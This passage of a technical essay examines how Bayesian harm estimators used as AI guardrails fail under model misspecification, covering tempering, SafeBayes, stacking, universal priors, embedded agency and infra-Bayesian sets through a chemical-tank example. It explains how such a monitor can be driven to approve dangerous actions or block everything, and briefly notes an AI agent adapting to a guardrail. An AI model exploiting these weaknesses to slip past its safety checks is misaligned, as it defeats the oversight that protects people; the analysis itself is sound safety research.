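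A different loss can remove the influence of outliers, which tempering can't do. Suppose nine of ten pressure readings are 8 bar and a glitch makes the other 80 bar. An analyst who assumes normally distributed noise and starts from a flat prior gets a posterior for the typical pressure centred on the mean, 15.2 bar, whatever the value of η. If the loss is instead the absolute distance from each reading, the posterior peaks at the median, 8 bar.

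In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) developed a version for simulators that have no formula for the likelihood. They train a network once on simulated data to approximate the likelihood, then update with a loss that gives little weight to extreme observations. In one test where 10% of the data were outliers on one side, a standard neural method badly misjudged the spread and skewness of the distribution, while the new method stayed close to the correct values. They also prove that outliers can have only a limited effect on the result. They point out that tempering has no such guarantee because it discounts good and corrupted observations equally.

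This robustness is risky for a harm estimator, because an extreme reading may be the first sign of danger. In the earlier example with five readings, three spikes give a harm estimate of about 19%. A loss that filters out the spikes as glitches leaves only the two ordinary readings, which are evidence against a crack, and the estimate falls to 1.4%. Before choosing such a loss, the developers need some reason to think that extreme readings come from faulty instruments rather than faulty tanks.

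### A regression that standard Bayes gets wrong

The best-known case for tempering is an experiment in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014). The model class contained a good answer, but the ordinary posterior moved away from it as data accumulated.

Each observation had 50 input variables and one outcome. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise, and the other 46 inputs were irrelevant. In the control version, the noise always had a variance of 1/40. In the misspecified version, a fair coin was flipped for each observation. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the observation was generated as in the control version but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance was still 1/40.

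The class contained linear models that used the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50, with standard priors on the coefficients and the noise. All of them assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was false in the second version. Even then, the model with four inputs and the right coefficients gave the correct average outcome for any inputs and was the closest member to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

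In the control version, standard Bayes did very well, and allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 made almost no difference. In the misspecified version, it overfitted by giving most of the posterior to models with many irrelevant inputs, even though the points at zero lie exactly where the correct model predicts. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model, and it also underestimated its errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and recovery took longer with 100 inputs than with 50.

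Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the difference between an average of models and any single model. When complicated models agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, their average forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere. This imitates the uneven noise, which no single model in the class can do. The average therefore gets a good logarithmic score even though the individual models have poor coefficients.

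Lowering η restored good performance. With the η their algorithm chose, the posterior quickly concentrated on models with four inputs. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control version to reach a given accuracy, which is reasonable when half the observations carry almost no information. In a related experiment with polynomial curves and 100 observations, the algorithm chose an η of about 0.4.

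Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the setup to make Bayes fail, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect was weaker when the easy points were only near zero, and one standard prior prevented it until they increased the share of easy points. Even so, the experiment gives a good reason to use tempering when the model class contains a theory that is right about the quantity of interest but wrong about the noise.

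### The SafeBayes algorithm

SafeBayes is the algorithm that chose η in these experiments. It works as follows:

1. List some candidate values of η. The main experiments used 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 21% smaller than the one before.
2. For each η, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the observations that came earlier.
3. Calculate each theory's loss on the next observation, which is minus the log of the probability that the theory gave it. Average these losses over the tempered posterior.
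4. Add up the averages over the whole dataset.
5. Choose the η with the smallest total. If several tie, take the largest.

Step 3 averages the losses of the individual theories. A more conventional Bayesian method would average the theories' probabilities first and then take the log, which favors the averaged forecasts that caused the problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried this, it chose values of η close to 1 and did not improve the predictions. The two scores are nearly equal when the posterior is concentrated on theories that make similar predictions, so SafeBayes lowers η substantially only when the ordinary posterior is not concentrated.

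An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees that, with the chosen η, an average of the successive posteriors concentrates on the closest theory in the class. The theorem requires a limit on how much the theories' probabilities for any observation can differ, and normal distributions do not satisfy this condition.

The posterior should not concentrate on the closest theory if that theory is wrong about harm. With C outside the class, A and B assign the same probability to a spike at each reading, so every η has the same total loss and the tie rule returns η = 1. In the drift-log example, the class contains A and the false but more alarming theory D (corrosion has thinned the wall). A fits the log better, so the expected loss is lowest for the η that shifts weight from D to A fastest. Among the candidates, that is again η = 1, and the harm estimate falls to about 1%.

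### Coarsened posteriors and stacking

Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed the coarsened posterior, which conditions on the recorded data being close to what some theory in the class would produce, instead of matching it exactly. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) notes that a loss-based posterior approximates the coarsened one in large samples. In Miller and Dunson's main version, the approximation is a tempered posterior with η = *a* ÷ (*a* + *n*), where *n* is the number of observations and *a* reflects how accurate the analyst expects the class to be. The data then never count for more than *a* observations. With the two wrong coins, this prevents the runaway confidence that a fixed η only delays.

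Stacking drops the posterior over theories and chooses weights for their forecasts directly. In the usual version, analysts leave out one observation at a time, fit every model to the rest, and find the weights whose combined forecast gives the omitted observations the highest average log probability. Yao adds that stacking is unaffected by duplicate models. Under Bayesian averaging, an estimator that gave each of 50 rewordings of the sensor theory a full prior would multiply that theory's influence.

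Zulj and colleagues prove that, for certain regression models, stacking eventually predicts as well as the best possible weighting of the same candidates. That is a guarantee about prediction within the class, and the drift log illustrates how little it says about harm. A puts the chance of upward drift at 25% and D puts it at 50%, while the true figure is 30%. Stacking eventually gives A a weight of 80% and D a weight of 20%, because that mixture predicts 30%. The combined harm figure is then

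0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.148

or 14.8%, and the guardrail blocks the action. But D earned its weight by correcting the drift forecast. If the cracked tank had drifted upwards 25% of the time, D would have had a weight of zero and the harm figure would have been 1%.

### Amortized tempering and what its output means

Until recently, trying several values of η meant running a slow sampler for each one. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, train a single network that takes both the data and η as inputs, so a user can try many values almost at once. They train it either by reweighting ordinary simulations or by generating new examples from an approximation to the tempered distribution. On four benchmark problems, the network was broadly comparable to slow samplers, but it did worse on harder problems and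 at some extreme values of η. When they applied it to real recordings from neurons, most parameter estimates changed little between η = 0.1 and η = 2.

Simulations drawn from the prior can easily leave out a rare fault such as C, and the reweighting method cannot recover explanations absent from the simulations. Sun and colleagues also warn that a small η makes the result sensitive to a bad prior, and that people may mistake a tempered posterior for a fully Bayesian one.

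McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish a belief posterior, which gives the probability of each theory, from a decision posterior, which gives the weight to put on each theory under a chosen loss and a chosen penalty for moving away from the prior. A loss-based posterior is a belief posterior only if the loss equals minus the log-likelihood of some set of theories, up to a scale factor and an added term that depends only on the data.

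Tempering the spike readings with η = 0.5 gives A, B and C the same weights that an ordinary Bayesian would give them if she thought that a crack causes a spike 63% of the time and the other faults do so 22% of the time, rather than the 80% and 10% in the plant's own theories. If the class also contained a theory with a third spike probability, no set of altered theories would reproduce the tempered weights. The 5.6% in the table is therefore not the probability of a rupture under the plant's stated theories, and the developers need separate evidence before they compare it with a threshold meant for probabilities.

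Bissiri and colleagues regard their posterior as a valid statement of belief about which parameter value minimises the expected loss. Even on that reading, the posterior expresses belief about which theory fits best, not which one is true.

McAlinn and Takanashi add that the sum in the divisor is no longer evidence for or against a model class. Adding a constant to the loss for every observation changes the sum but not the posterior. Engineers can still compare the totals that two samplers find for the same tempered target, but they can't use such totals to decide whether a class that includes cracks is better than one that doesn't.

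### When the missing part is the cause of harm

A new update rule can help when the class contains a correct theory of harm and the error lies elsewhere, such as in the assumed noise, in dependence between readings or in a few corrupted records. It can also improve predictions of data like those already in the record. It cannot supply a missing cause of harm. Ray and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on three variables and fitted a model that left out the most influential one. Changing η altered the uncertainty in the other two coefficients, but the model could not respond to the missing variable at any η.

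Tempering can still help if the guardrail acts on the most alarming theory in a credible set instead of averaging, because a wider posterior can keep a false but usefully alarming theory in the set for longer. Suppose the guardrail keeps theories with a posterior of at least 1%. After 100 entries in the drift log, D typically has a posterior of 0.05% under Bayes' rule, so the guardrail reports A's harm estimate of 1%. With η = 0.5, D has a posterior of 2.2%, so the guardrail reports D's estimate of 70% and blocks the action. D is wrong about the cause, but the tank is about to fail.

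With a fixed η this protection is temporary, because D typically drops out after about 120 entries instead of 60. A coarsened posterior that never counts the log as more than 50 entries would keep D at about 2.2% or above indefinitely. If the sensor really were at fault, D's posterior would settle at about 0.14%, which is low enough for the plant to operate normally. These numbers work well partly because they were easy to pick with hindsight. With a limit of 70 entries, D would eventually drop out even if the tank were cracked.

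The worst-case rule also removes the main danger of tempering when C is in the class. With η = 0.5, C's posterior is 4.9%, high enough to keep it in the set, so the guardrail reports 0.9. The credible-set guarantee still holds for any η between 0 and 1. Its proof requires that the ratio of each rival's likelihood to the true theory's average at most one when the truth generates the data. Raising that ratio to a power below one cannot push its average above one. But whatever η is, the guarantee requires the truth to be in the class, and the worst-case rule requires at least one alarming member.

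### Choosing and reporting η

There is no standard way to choose η. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) lists methods that match the information gained from the data to the information gained in an ordinary Bayesian update, and others that adjust credible sets until they have the right coverage. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the choice as known to be difficult.

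The methods for setting η can also disagree. In the experiment with the omitted variable, Ray and colleagues compared five of them on samples of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations. With SafeBayes and one form of cross-validation, η settled near a constant. With cross-validation on the probabilities of held-out outcomes, η shrank roughly in proportion to one over the sample size, so the effective sample size hardly grew. This is probably because the model's assumed noise was too small, and only uncertainty about the coefficients could widen its forecasts.

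Comparing simulated data with real data is not a reliable way to choose the learning rate η either. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that, in a standard linear model with known noise, one such check gives the same result for every η. With unknown noise and a standard prior, the η that the check selects does not depend on the observed data.

Developers of a harm estimator should therefore base η on a specific fault where they can. For example, η = 0.4 is clearly justified if 1,000 correlated readings carry as much information as 400 independent ones. Developers should also choose η before they see the harm estimate. Otherwise, someone who wants the pressure increase approved could choose 0.4 only because it brings the 19.1% estimate below the threshold.

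The report to the operator should give the harm estimate at η = 1, at the chosen η and at a range of other values, and the guardrail should act on the highest of these estimates unless the developers can justify a lower one. This causes some false alarms, but it prevents tempering from lowering an estimate without the operator knowing. After 100 entries in the drift log, for example, the estimate is about 1% at η = 1 and 23% at η = 0.1, which would prompt an operator to ask about the thinned wall. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing calibration results, predictive checks and a comparison with a slower sampler as well. An estimate that hardly changes with η is not reassuring by itself, because with C outside the class the estimate stays between 1.2% and 1.4% for every η from 1 down to 0.

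## Whether universal or natural-language hypothesis spaces remove the problem

No update rule can add a cause of harm that the model class lacks, so developers might try to build a class that leaves nothing out. This would fix the oversight at the chemical plant. The operators never thought of cracks, but theory C (the cracked wall) fits in a sentence or a short program, so a class that contains every sentence or program gives C a prior above zero. The estimator still has to find C, score it correctly and give it enough weight to change the decision.

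### The case for a universal class

The best-known universal class comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to predict a sequence by averaging over every program that could compute it. Li and Teng define this average in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) for a fixed universal computer, which can run any program. The class contains every probability distribution over sequences that some program can generate from random bits. If the shortest such program is K bits long, the distribution's prior is 2^−K divided by the sum of the corresponding terms for all distributions in the class. That sum is at most one, so the prior is at least 2^−K.

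The earlier limit on an average's total log loss applies here too, so this average, or mixture, falls behind the true process by at most K bits. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the errors in the predicted probabilities, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives as

total expected squared error < K × ln 2 + a constant

The total covers every prediction the mixture will ever make. For a true process that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 69 plus the constant. The data need not be independent, and the process may change over time as long as a program can describe the change.

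This result is remarkable, but it still allows disastrous errors. Estimating a 1.2% chance of a rupture when the true probability is 90% adds about 1.6 to the total, counting the errors on both "rupture" and "no rupture". A limit of 69 allows about 44 such errors, and the tank could be destroyed after the first.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar breadth when they assume that the class contains a correct causal model. "Correct" means that conditioning the prior on that model gives exactly the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption because those probabilities also cover which facts end up in the dataset. They defend it by citing the expressiveness of language, mathematics and code, together with the Church–Turing thesis.

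Under that thesis, a computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation, but this doesn't imply that the world follows such a calculation, and known scientific models are mostly approximations. A close approximation may be enough in practice. If a program's divergence from the true process is one billionth per pressure reading, then after a billion readings its likelihood is lower than that of the true process by a factor of only about 2.7 on average.

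In his 2024 post, Bengio offers a fallback. If the class does not include the correct hypothesis, it should at least include the best one that a human could conceive by combining pieces of existing theories. He expects human theories to have fairly high priors, because a system can refer to a published theory by its place in the literature instead of spelling it out. An index to 100 million documents needs only 27 bits. The fallback is attractive for familiar hazards such as cracks, but it does not meet the conditions of the credible-set harm bound, which requires the true theory.

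### Approximating a mixture that nobody can compute

No program can compute Solomonoff's mixture exactly, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as a quantity that a program can approximate from below. As the program runs more candidates for longer, its total rises towards the correct value, but nothing in the calculation shows how far away that value is. At the plant, the total could stay at 0.000795 for a year before a program for C added the missing 0.0002. A harm probability is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as they increase.

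A trained network could replace the mixture. Li and Teng describe a 2024 proposal by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, who train networks on sequences from programs of limited length and running time. Developers could relax those limits as the networks and training data grow.

Li and Teng ask what happens when the network is nearly perfect. Suppose its total log loss, on sequences drawn from the mixture, is within η bits of the minimum. (This η is unrelated to the learning rate of a tempered posterior.) They prove that if the true process has prior w, then

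total squared error ≤ about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The η/w term can make the error bound large. If w is 2^−20, about one in a million, the exact mixture's total error is at most about 14, but the bound for a network only a thousandth of a bit from the minimum is about 1,170.

Li and Teng also show that errors of this order can occur. For example, the network could be changed to predict by coin toss the 1,000 symbols that follow an opening with a probability of one in a million under the mixture. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss when the opening appears, so together they add at most a thousandth of a bit on average under the mixture. If the true process always produces that opening, the network makes all 1,000 bad predictions.

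By contrast, the network's average extra error, weighted by the priors of the processes, is at most 0.7 × η, or 0.0007 here. A developer who checked only this average would think the network was almost perfect, much as the GFlowNet's average loss stayed near zero while it missed C. Training on a finite dataset can make the problem worse, because the network may assign zero probability to events missing from its training data.

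One remedy is to reserve a share of the training data for an important family of processes. Li and Teng show that the error limit then depends on that share and not on how rare the family was originally. If 1% of the training sequences come from cracked tanks, the penalty is at most of order 100 × η, even if the original prior probability of cracks was one in a trillion.

This also changes what the network learns. With the plant's original prior of 1% on cracks, such training raises the effective prior to nearly 2% and the harm estimate from 19.1% to about 31%. The estimate errs on the side of caution, and developers can correct it if they know the share of data reserved. But they can reserve data only for a family of hypotheses they have already thought of.

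### The choice of language

A theory's length depends on the language that describes it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this has a limited effect on sequence prediction. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing computers changes the theory's length, K, by at most a constant. If the translation program is 50 bits long, the bound on total squared error rises by at most about 35.

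The same 50 bits can change a theory's prior by a factor of 10^15. Enough data would outweigh this, but the guardrail has to allow or block the pressure increase now, and some theories make the same predictions about all the available data. Theory W from the earlier weld example matches theory A (the noisy sensor) on every past reading but predicts certain rupture at 12 bar, where A puts the risk at 1%. If W takes three more bits to write than A, and all other theories have negligible weight, the harm estimate is 12.0% and the guardrail blocks the action. In a language where W takes six more bits than A, the estimate is 2.5% and the guardrail allows it.

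Leike and Hutter show how badly such a choice can affect AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a universal prior over environments. For any computable policy, they construct a universal prior that puts most of its weight on a world that is normal until the agent departs from that policy, and then never rewards it again. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects to do tolerably well, so it never gathers evidence that departing would go unpunished.

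These results do not apply directly to a harm estimator, because it only predicts. But a guardrail that acts on its predictions can get stuck in a similar way. If the guardrail blocks every increase to 12 bar because of W, nobody observes the tank at 12 bar, and W keeps its weight. Leike and Hutter saw no solution in sight to the question of how to choose a universal computer. Natural language raises the same difficulty, because a hazard that nobody has named takes more words to describe than one with an everyday name.

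### An estimator inside the world it describes

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that a real reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. Their character Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside her environment and is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. They conclude that the true universe is not in the hypothesis space of an agent like Emmy, which undermines many theoretical guarantees. A harm estimator is in Emmy's position because its computers and the people who act on its answers are part of the world it models.

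A short program can generate an enormous world, and a program can even print its own text, so the world's size alone doesn't prove that the true explanation is missing from the hypothesis space. But to score a theory, the estimator must work out what it predicts, and it cannot finish a step-by-step simulation of a world that contains the estimator running that same simulation. Lewandowski's *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* proves a related result, that an automaton running inside its environment always faces constraints like those of an agent that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

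Wyeth and Hutter make the objection precise for AIXI. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the history of its actions and observations comes from a process outside the class. In their example, each observation simply repeats the agent's last action. If an adversary picks the actions, the universal mixture over whole histories can fail to learn this rule. AIXI might never choose such actions, and a rescaled version of the mixture does learn deterministic worlds. Still, the example shows that a universal class can miss an obvious regularity when part of the data comes from outside the class.

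Theorists have a partial answer in the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A hypothesis class that includes such programs can also include worlds that contain the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use this construction to design agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The agents' hypothesis class includes every computable universe and satisfies the "grain of truth" condition, another name for realizability in this setting. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective oracles but see a serious limitation in the theory's assumption of unlimited computation.

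The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues handles one part of the problem differently. Suppose the plant publishes a forecast of the chance of rupture, and the operators vent the tank whenever the forecast is 5% or more. No published forecast can then be correct, because if it is 5% or more, the operators vent and the risk is only 1%, and if it is lower, they don't vent and the risk is 19.1%.

Bengio and colleagues avoid a contradiction in the posterior by treating the published forecast as an action that can change the risk. The Predictor can then assign a risk of 1% after a forecast of 5% or more and 19.1% otherwise. Separate software chooses which forecast to publish. If no forecast would match the risk that results from publishing it, the software chooses one with roughly the smallest mismatch, which here is 5%.

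These concerns are mostly remote for a storage tank, because a good theory of the tank does not need to describe the computer running the estimator. They are more serious for an AI agent that studies the guardrail and adapts to it, because the estimator's behaviour is then one of the causes of harm.

### From a sentence to a likelihood

A program in Solomonoff's class defines a probability for every possible sequence of data, but a sentence such as "there is a crack in the tank wall" does not. Using Bayes' rule to compare that sentence with "the sensor is noisy" requires knowing how probable the pressure readings are if each sentence is true. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the trained Predictor provides these probabilities.

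In the earlier example of five readings with three spikes, a deep crack gives each reading an 80% chance of spiking, and the other faults give it a 10% chance. A scoring network might treat "crack" as a hairline crack, which gives each reading only a 15% chance of spiking.

| Network's reading of "crack" | Posterior of the crack theory | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep crack | 20.3% | 19.4% |
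| Hairline crack | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Either, with equal probability | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Every row assumes a 90% probability of rupture given a crack. In the second row, the right sentence is in the class and the sampler draws it exactly as often as its score warrants. The guardrail still approves the action because the harm estimate is below its 5% threshold. A hypothesis here is a sentence together with how the network interprets it, so the correct explanation is outside the class even though the right sentence is in it. The network's scoring has made the model misspecified again.

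Bengio and colleagues call the property they need semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage if it never confidently rules out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically justify doing so. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty, as in the last row of the table, where the guardrail blocks the action.

They assume that a Predictor will acquire semantic coverage with enough data and computation. One reason they give is that language models already handle meaning well, although they acknowledge that this does not guarantee that a statement about the world will be read as intended. They also argue that a wrong reading would be hard to maintain. For example, the word "crack" appears in inspection reports, translations, laboratory measurements and accident records, and a network that misread it would need a more complicated explanation for all of these.

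That argument is stronger for common words than for rare hazards, because there are few records of rare hazards that could reveal a misinterpretation. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing the assumption with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. These tests would catch a network that treats "crack" and "fracture" differently, but could miss one that consistently treats both as meaning something harmless. Developers therefore also need to compare the network's probabilities with readings from tanks known to be cracked.

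Asking for programs instead of sentences avoids part of the problem, because a program can define its own likelihood. In the earlier *Large Language Bayes* example, nearly all the models the language model wrote were usable. This is encouraging for scoring hypotheses, but it does not show whether any of the models is true.

### What a long theory costs in the harm bound

The credible-set bound needs a cut-off α below δ times the prior of the true theory. A universal class makes that prior positive but can make it extremely small. With δ at 5%:

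| Length of the true theory | Prior | α must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 × 10^−3 | 5 × 10^−5 |
| 20 bits | 1 × 10^−6 | 5 × 10^−8 |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10^−31 | 4 × 10^−32 |
| 1,000 bits | 9 × 10^−302 | 5 × 10^−303 |

Bengio and colleagues point out that the credible set is always finite, but it can be enormous because each new theory needs to raise the running total of posterior probability by only a tiny fraction. If the leading theory has half the posterior and the true theory is 100 bits long, the set can contain up to about 2 × 10^31 theories. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of uncompressed text, so a complete theory of a chemical plant would be far longer.

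Some of those theories will predict disaster for almost any action. For example, one theory might add to the leading theory a clause that the tank explodes the next time someone raises the pressure, and it would fit every past reading just as well as the leading theory does. If the clause takes 50 bits, the new theory's posterior is about 4 × 10^−16, which is still about 10^16 times the cut-off. The guardrail therefore keeps the theory and reports certain disaster. A long safety record does not help much, because a clause that puts the explosion on the thousand-and-first increase needs only a few more bits.

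With this cut-off, the guardrail would block any action for which such a clause takes fewer than about 100 bits. The exploding-bandit experiment showed a milder form of this overcaution with only 1,024 theories. More data may not fix the problem, because some simple theories might wrongly predict harm however large the dataset is, as Bengio and colleagues recognise.

Developers could make the guardrail usable by choosing a larger α, but this weakens the guarantee. If α is one in a million, the guarantee covers only true theories of 15 bits or fewer, which is less than two characters of text. Averaging over the theories avoids the excess caution, since the exploding-tank theory adds almost nothing to an average. But the average is not guaranteed to be at least as high as the true probability of harm.

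### A hypothesis that the generator never proposes

If people can describe a hazard and a network can score it properly, a universal class replaces the misspecification problem with a search problem. C now has a positive prior and a high likelihood, so the exact estimate includes it. If the estimator still gives 1.2%, it is because the sampler never proposed C.

Further search can then find C, but without guidance it may take impossibly long. A computer checking 10^18 programs per second would need about 40,000 years to go through every 100-bit string. A practical system therefore considers only a tiny part of its official class, and the learned generator determines which part.

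In the 2026 design, that generator is the Explainer. Given a question, it proposes a small set of statements that might be relevant, sometimes with a structure showing how they depend on each other. The Predictor then estimates how probable each statement is and how it affects the answer. For a question about a rupture at the plant, the Explainer might propose "the sensor is noisy" and "the valve is sticking". The system uses the Predictor's probabilities to sample whether each statement is true, then averages the resulting answers.

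This arrangement can sometimes give the right estimate even when the Explainer omits the true explanation. Suppose the Explainer proposes only "the sensor is noisy". An accurate Predictor gives this a probability of 60.3%. It puts the chance of rupture at 1% if the statement is true and about 47% if it is false. The average is still 19.1%, because "the sensor is not noisy" includes the case of a crack. A sampler that draws complete theories lacks this protection.

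However, the Predictor can give that 47% only if it has learned it, and what it learns depends partly on the Explainer, whose proposals determine which unobserved causes the Predictor is trained on. If the Explainer never proposes cracks, the Predictor has to infer their importance from whatever else it has learned. It might then treat "not a noisy sensor" as meaning "a sticking valve" and put the chance of rupture at 2%.

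Bengio's 2024 post suggests giving the system all the theories in the scientific literature. If this worked, the system would miss only theories that humans also miss, and it could predict any harm that a human could predict from a plausible published theory. This should help with cracks, which engineers understand well. It should help less when harm depends on a combination of causes, because the literature will not describe most combinations. A thousand known faults, for example, can form about 166 million different groups of three.

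Existing experiments also suggest that a model can fail to propose an answer it is able to express. In the earlier arithmetic test by Wang, Lu and Wang, a small language model could write any of the correct expressions, but even the best repair that did not use the full list found only about a fifth of them. Arithmetic is an easy case because a computer can check every answer immediately. Developers of an Explainer should therefore measure how often it proposes hazards that they kept out of training, rather than infer coverage from what its language can express.

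### Partial hypotheses and sets of distributions

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring one theory to describe everything. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list as an open problem finding harm bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. With such bounds, the prior would not need to give positive weight to a model that is correct about the entire world.

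A partial theory of the tank might be that the wall has a crack and that cracked tanks often rupture at high pressure. It would leave out the sensor's noise and the operators' habits, so it could be much shorter than a complete theory. If someone proved a similar bound for partial theories, a 20-bit one would need a cut-off of about 5 × 10^−8 instead of 4 × 10^−32. Such a bound is hard to prove because a partial theory does not give a probability for all the data, so Bayes' rule cannot compare it with other theories in the usual way.

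Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to overcome this obstacle. It replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions that contains every way of filling in what the partial theory leaves open. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced it in a 2020 series of posts, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites.

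*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines an imprecise belief as a non-empty set of distributions that is closed, so it includes its limits, and convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. The expected reward under the belief is the lowest expected reward under any member. For harm, the corresponding figure is the highest probability that any member gives. If a partial theory puts the chance of rupture between 60% and 95%, the guardrail should act on 95%.

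The true process now only has to belong to one of the sets, so it can be too complicated for anyone to write down, or even uncomputable. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the universal mixture can fail to learn that each observation repeats the last action. A partial theory can specify that rule and leave the actions open, so the true history satisfies it whatever actions the adversary picks.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* also describes what an agent can gain from learning with such sets. Suppose two partial theories of the plant are both true, and one guarantees a profit of at least 2 a day under the best policy while the other guarantees at least 5. An algorithm with low regret, meaning a small shortfall against these guarantees, will eventually average about 5 a day or more.

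For a harm estimator, the weakness of this result is that it only guarantees average reward. An algorithm can learn from a bad day and make up the loss later, but later rewards cannot make up for an explosion at a plant. The guarantee therefore suits repeated, recoverable decisions better than a single dangerous one.

The credible-set rule also acts on the worst case, but it considers a list of complete theories, and its guarantee requires one of them to be exactly right. A partial theory, expressed as a set of distributions, only has to contain the true distribution, but it is less precise. The set of all distributions certainly contains the true one, but for every action it also includes a distribution under which that action is certain to cause harm, so a worst-case rule would block every action. A useful partial theory must therefore be broad enough to include the true distribution but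 specific enough to allow harmless actions.

A person or a network must also propose the hypothesis. At the plant, the rule that tanks with unexplained pressure spikes sometimes rupture would have been enough to block the pressure increase, as long as the rule's worst-case probability of rupture for this tank was above 5%.
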